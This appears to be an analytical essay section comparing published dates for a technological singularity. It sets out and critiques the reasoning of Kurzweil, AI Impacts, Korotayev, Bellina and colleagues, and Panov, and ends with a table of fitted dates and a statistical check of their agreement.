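In his 2006 reply to Kelly, Kurzweil compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from which light cannot escape. Density is finite there, but an outside observer can hardly see past it. He argues that people likewise find it hard to see past a profound transformation of their own history, although they can still reason about what lies beyond. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he again calls the word a metaphor, but takes it from the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics break down. He also expects people to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt. *The Prophet*, a review of the 2024 book in The New Republic, calls his Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design".

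An event horizon of this kind has no fixed place on a growth curve, and Kurzweil agrees that the singularity is not a discrete event. When the ARPANET grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the same three doublings took it from 10 million nodes to 80 million, with far greater consequences. To get a date, Kurzweil therefore has to choose the level at which computing transforms human life.

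He does this without using the milestone chart. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his argument for 2045 roughly as follows:

1. A human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second, so all human brains together perform about 10^26.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
3. By then the world will spend about $10^12 a year on computing, which is 10^9 times $1,000. A year's new hardware will therefore perform at least 10^26 calculations per second, as many as all human brains.
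4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, and a year's new hardware will be a billion times as powerful as all human brains.

Kurzweil puts the singularity at step 4 because he thinks the events of the early 2030s will not yet expand human intelligence profoundly. AI Impacts sees no clear reason for this. Producing machine intelligence equal to all of humanity's every year might already be very disruptive, and nothing in the argument requires a factor of a billion. With a factor of a thousand, the same growth would put the singularity in the second half of the 2030s.

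The four steps also cover only hardware. Kurzweil argues separately that research on the brain will provide the software in time, because the resolution of brain scanners and the amount of data they produce double about every year. AI Impacts objects that he never works out how many years this research will take.

The assumed growth in hardware from 10^17 to 10^26 requires 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months. But on a question-and-answer page about the 2005 book, Kurzweil says that the power of information technology doubles about every year. At that rate, 30 doublings would take 30 years, and step 4 would come in the early 2060s. The 2045 date therefore depends on doubling times that keep getting shorter.

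In the 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. That is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months, whereas yearly doublings would have given a factor of about 260,000. Kurzweil nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule". He cites good evidence for this in AI systems that mastered Go and passed bar exams sooner than experts expected, but he calculated 2045 from the price of computing, which has fallen more slowly than he predicted.

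### Korotayev's turning point

Korotayev sees no reason to expect a huge acceleration around 2027 or 2029. He thinks the dates indicate an inflection point, after which the pace of change will slow in the long run.

Korotayev's main reason is world population. The hyperbola fitted to it has almost the same singularity date as his two milestone curves, but population stopped following that hyperbola in the early 1970s. In his view, von Foerster had discovered that a pattern of growth lasting thousands of years was about to end. Korotayev believes that the pace of milestones has already begun to slow in the same way.

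Korotayev dates the turn in both population and world output to 1973. He also cites Sergey Grinchenko, who calculated in 2001 from the stages of evolution that the singularity fell in 1981, and who regards the time since as a period of deceleration. The big historian David LePoire, whom Korotayev also cites, attributes the slowdown to costlier energy, limited resources, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the expense of looking after the environment. LePoire doesn't expect progress to stop, since half of all discoveries still lie ahead at the midpoint of a logistic learning curve.

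Korotayev's interpretation of t* as an inflection point does not come from his fit. At an inflection point, a curve that has been getting steeper begins to flatten, but the hyperbola he fitted gets steeper all the way to t*. Modis also predicts a slowdown, because he believes that all natural growth saturates, but he fitted a logistic curve, which can flatten if the data do.

The milestones don't show a slowdown before 2000 either. The last gap on the Modis list is 45 years, compared with 40 on the fitted curve. On Panov's list it is 41 years, compared with 46 on the refitted curve. But this is weak evidence against Korotayev, because both gaps began in 1950 and a slowdown from 1973 would have affected only about half of each.

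Population history also shows why t* doesn't predict when a slowdown will begin. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year, a rate that a hyperbola reaches 50 years before t*, or around 1977 if t* is 2027. The peak depended on how many children people had and how many survived, and the fitted curve contains no information about either.

The shortest possible gap between milestones determines when they stop following the fitted curve. On a hyperbola with a constant of 2 and a singularity date t* of 2029, the gaps shrink to ten years in 2009 and to one year in 2027. The pattern therefore fails 20 years before t* if the minimum gap is ten years, but only two years before if it is one year. After that, milestones could become rarer, as Korotayev expects, or keep arriving at the highest rate they had reached.

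Korotayev's best argument for a slowdown is in an appendix, where he reports calculations by Alexey Fomin. Fomin found that during human history, world population grew by a factor of about 2.8 from each of Panov's revolutions to the next. If a revolution requires population to grow that much, slower growth will delay the next one. The world had about 5.4 billion people in 1991, so the next revolution would need about 15 billion. The UN expects population to peak at 10.3 billion, so that revolution would never happen.

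However, Fomin's factor is not independent evidence that revolutions need more people. If population and milestones follow hyperbolas with the same t*, population automatically grows by the same factor from each milestone to the next. And if AI counts as a milestone in 2023, population had grown by a factor of only 1.5 since the previous one.

### A date from a model without limits

Bellina and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect a slowdown in many systems, because resources are finite. But they don't think anyone can infer one from t*, because their equations contain none of the limits that would cause it. They conclude that the date is "practically unrelated to any constraints or deceleration", and add that the discrete versions of their models have no singularity.

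Bellina and colleagues doubt that the fitted date, t*, can be read as the date of a great technological transition, and consider that reading closer to philosophical speculation. They also warn against matching fitted dates to events after the fact. Fits to economic output gave a singularity in 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008, but they regard the closeness as a coincidence.

The fitted date t* doesn't tell us what will end the growth or what will follow. But if milestones really follow a hyperbola, they have to leave it before t*, so the date limits how long the pattern can last. That limit isn't very useful, because population left its curve 50 years before its fitted date, and the 95% range for the Modis list runs from 2003 to 2058.

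### Panov's third arm of evolution

Panov treats the fitted date as a deadline. In *Evolution and Singularity*, Panov, LePoire and colleagues (2022) argue that evolution cannot become infinitely fast, so it has to change its mode as it approaches that point. They think the point is at most a few decades away, or that we have already entered a "zone of singularity". One possibility they consider is the slowdown described by Korotayev, who is a co-author.

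One interpretation divides the history of the universe into two "arms". In the first, matter formed atoms, galaxies, stars and planets at a slowing pace after the Big Bang. In the second, life and then civilisation developed at an increasing pace. A third arm may now be starting, and it is an open question whether it will slow down like the first.

Panov and colleagues also ask what the third arm will be made of. Evolution usually builds new things out of old ones, for example atoms from protons and animals from cells. They call this a strongly conservative link. The link between the first two arms was weaker. Life depends on heavy elements that formed in stars, but those elements don't contain stars and can exist without them.

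Panov and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. They argue that an AI that surpassed people in every respect could develop itself further, since people had been able to create it. It might then continue without humanity, as heavy elements do without stars. If such an AI is impossible, or doesn't want to separate from people, human minds and AI could become parts of one larger system.

The milestone dates support only the first step of this argument, that the old pattern has to end. Evolution has changed arms only once before, so there is too little evidence to predict how the next arm will behave. Panov and colleagues present most of their ideas as questions and aren't sure they have formulated them correctly. Their forecast is also hard to test, because they don't say when the zone of singularity begins or ends. Panov's fit put the singularity in 2004, and Korotayev reports that Panov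 soon began to study the slowdown of scientific and technological growth.

### Dates that agree and dates that do not

Korotayev calls it "really impressive" that the curves fitted to population, Panov's list and the Modis list give singularities in 2026.87, 2027 and 2029 respectively. He adds in a note that he wouldn't take the match too seriously and that much of it is coincidence, which is closer to the truth than calling it impressive.

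The three dates agree much more closely than we would expect even if the theory is right. With independent errors of 5.5 years for population and about 13 years for each list, three estimates of the same true date would fall within 2.1 years of each other only about 1% of the time.

The singularity dates fitted to the two lists also depend heavily on the last gap between milestones, which runs from 1950 to 1991 in Panov's list and from 1950 to 1995 in Modis's. On a hyperbola, the singularity date t* is the start of a gap plus C times its length. With C between 1.5 and 2, these two gaps give dates between about 2012 and 2040. A list compiled around 2000 that ended this way was therefore likely to give a date in the first half of this century, whatever its older milestones.

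The population date doesn't come from a list of milestones, but its data end in 1958. With data up to 1998, Johansen and Sornette's plain blow-up curve gave 2078. Bellina and colleagues used data from 1000 to 2020 and got 2084, with a stated error of 0.6 years. The population date therefore agrees with the dates from the milestone lists only if one ignores the four decades of population data after 1958 that were available when Modis and Panov compiled their lists.

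The historian Akop Nazaretyan claimed in 2017 that researchers had arrived "nearly unanimously" at a singularity around the middle of the century. He associates it with the next great threshold in history, which he expects to be more profound than the invention of farming. Korotayev replies that hardly anyone had calculated a date, and that Panov's date was 2004. Korotayev had earlier found a date of 2005 for world output, the same year that Rein Taagepera had calculated in 1976. The table lists these and other published dates.

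| Singularity date | Calculated from | By |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Stages of evolution | Grinchenko |
| 2004 | Panov list | Panov |
| 2005 | World output | Taagepera |
| 2005 | World output | Korotayev, earlier work |
| 2016 | Panov list | Bellina and colleagues |
| 2025 | Phases of history | Adams, second version |
| 2026.87 | World population | Von Foerster and two colleagues |
| 2027 | Panov list | Korotayev |
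| 2029 | Modis list | Korotayev |
| 2047 | World output | Roodman |
| 2048 | World output | Bellina and colleagues |
| 2052 | Population, output and share prices | Johansen and Sornette |
| 2058 | Modis list | Bellina and colleagues |
| 2084 | World population | Bellina and colleagues |
| Early 22nd century | Technology of the last 40,000 years | Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev |

Fits to Panov's list alone give 2004, 2016 or 2027, depending on who fits it and how. This 23-year spread is about ten times as wide as the spread among the three dates that agree.

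With so many dates, some are bound to be close together. Fifteen dates contain 455 groups of three. If the dates were scattered at random over 125 years, the expected number of groups spanning 2.1 years or less would be about 0.4, so finding one would not be very surprising. The real dates are more crowded in the first half of this century, which makes close matches more likely. The table contains a closer match than Korotayev's, since Panov's list gave 2004 and two separate fits to world output gave 2005.
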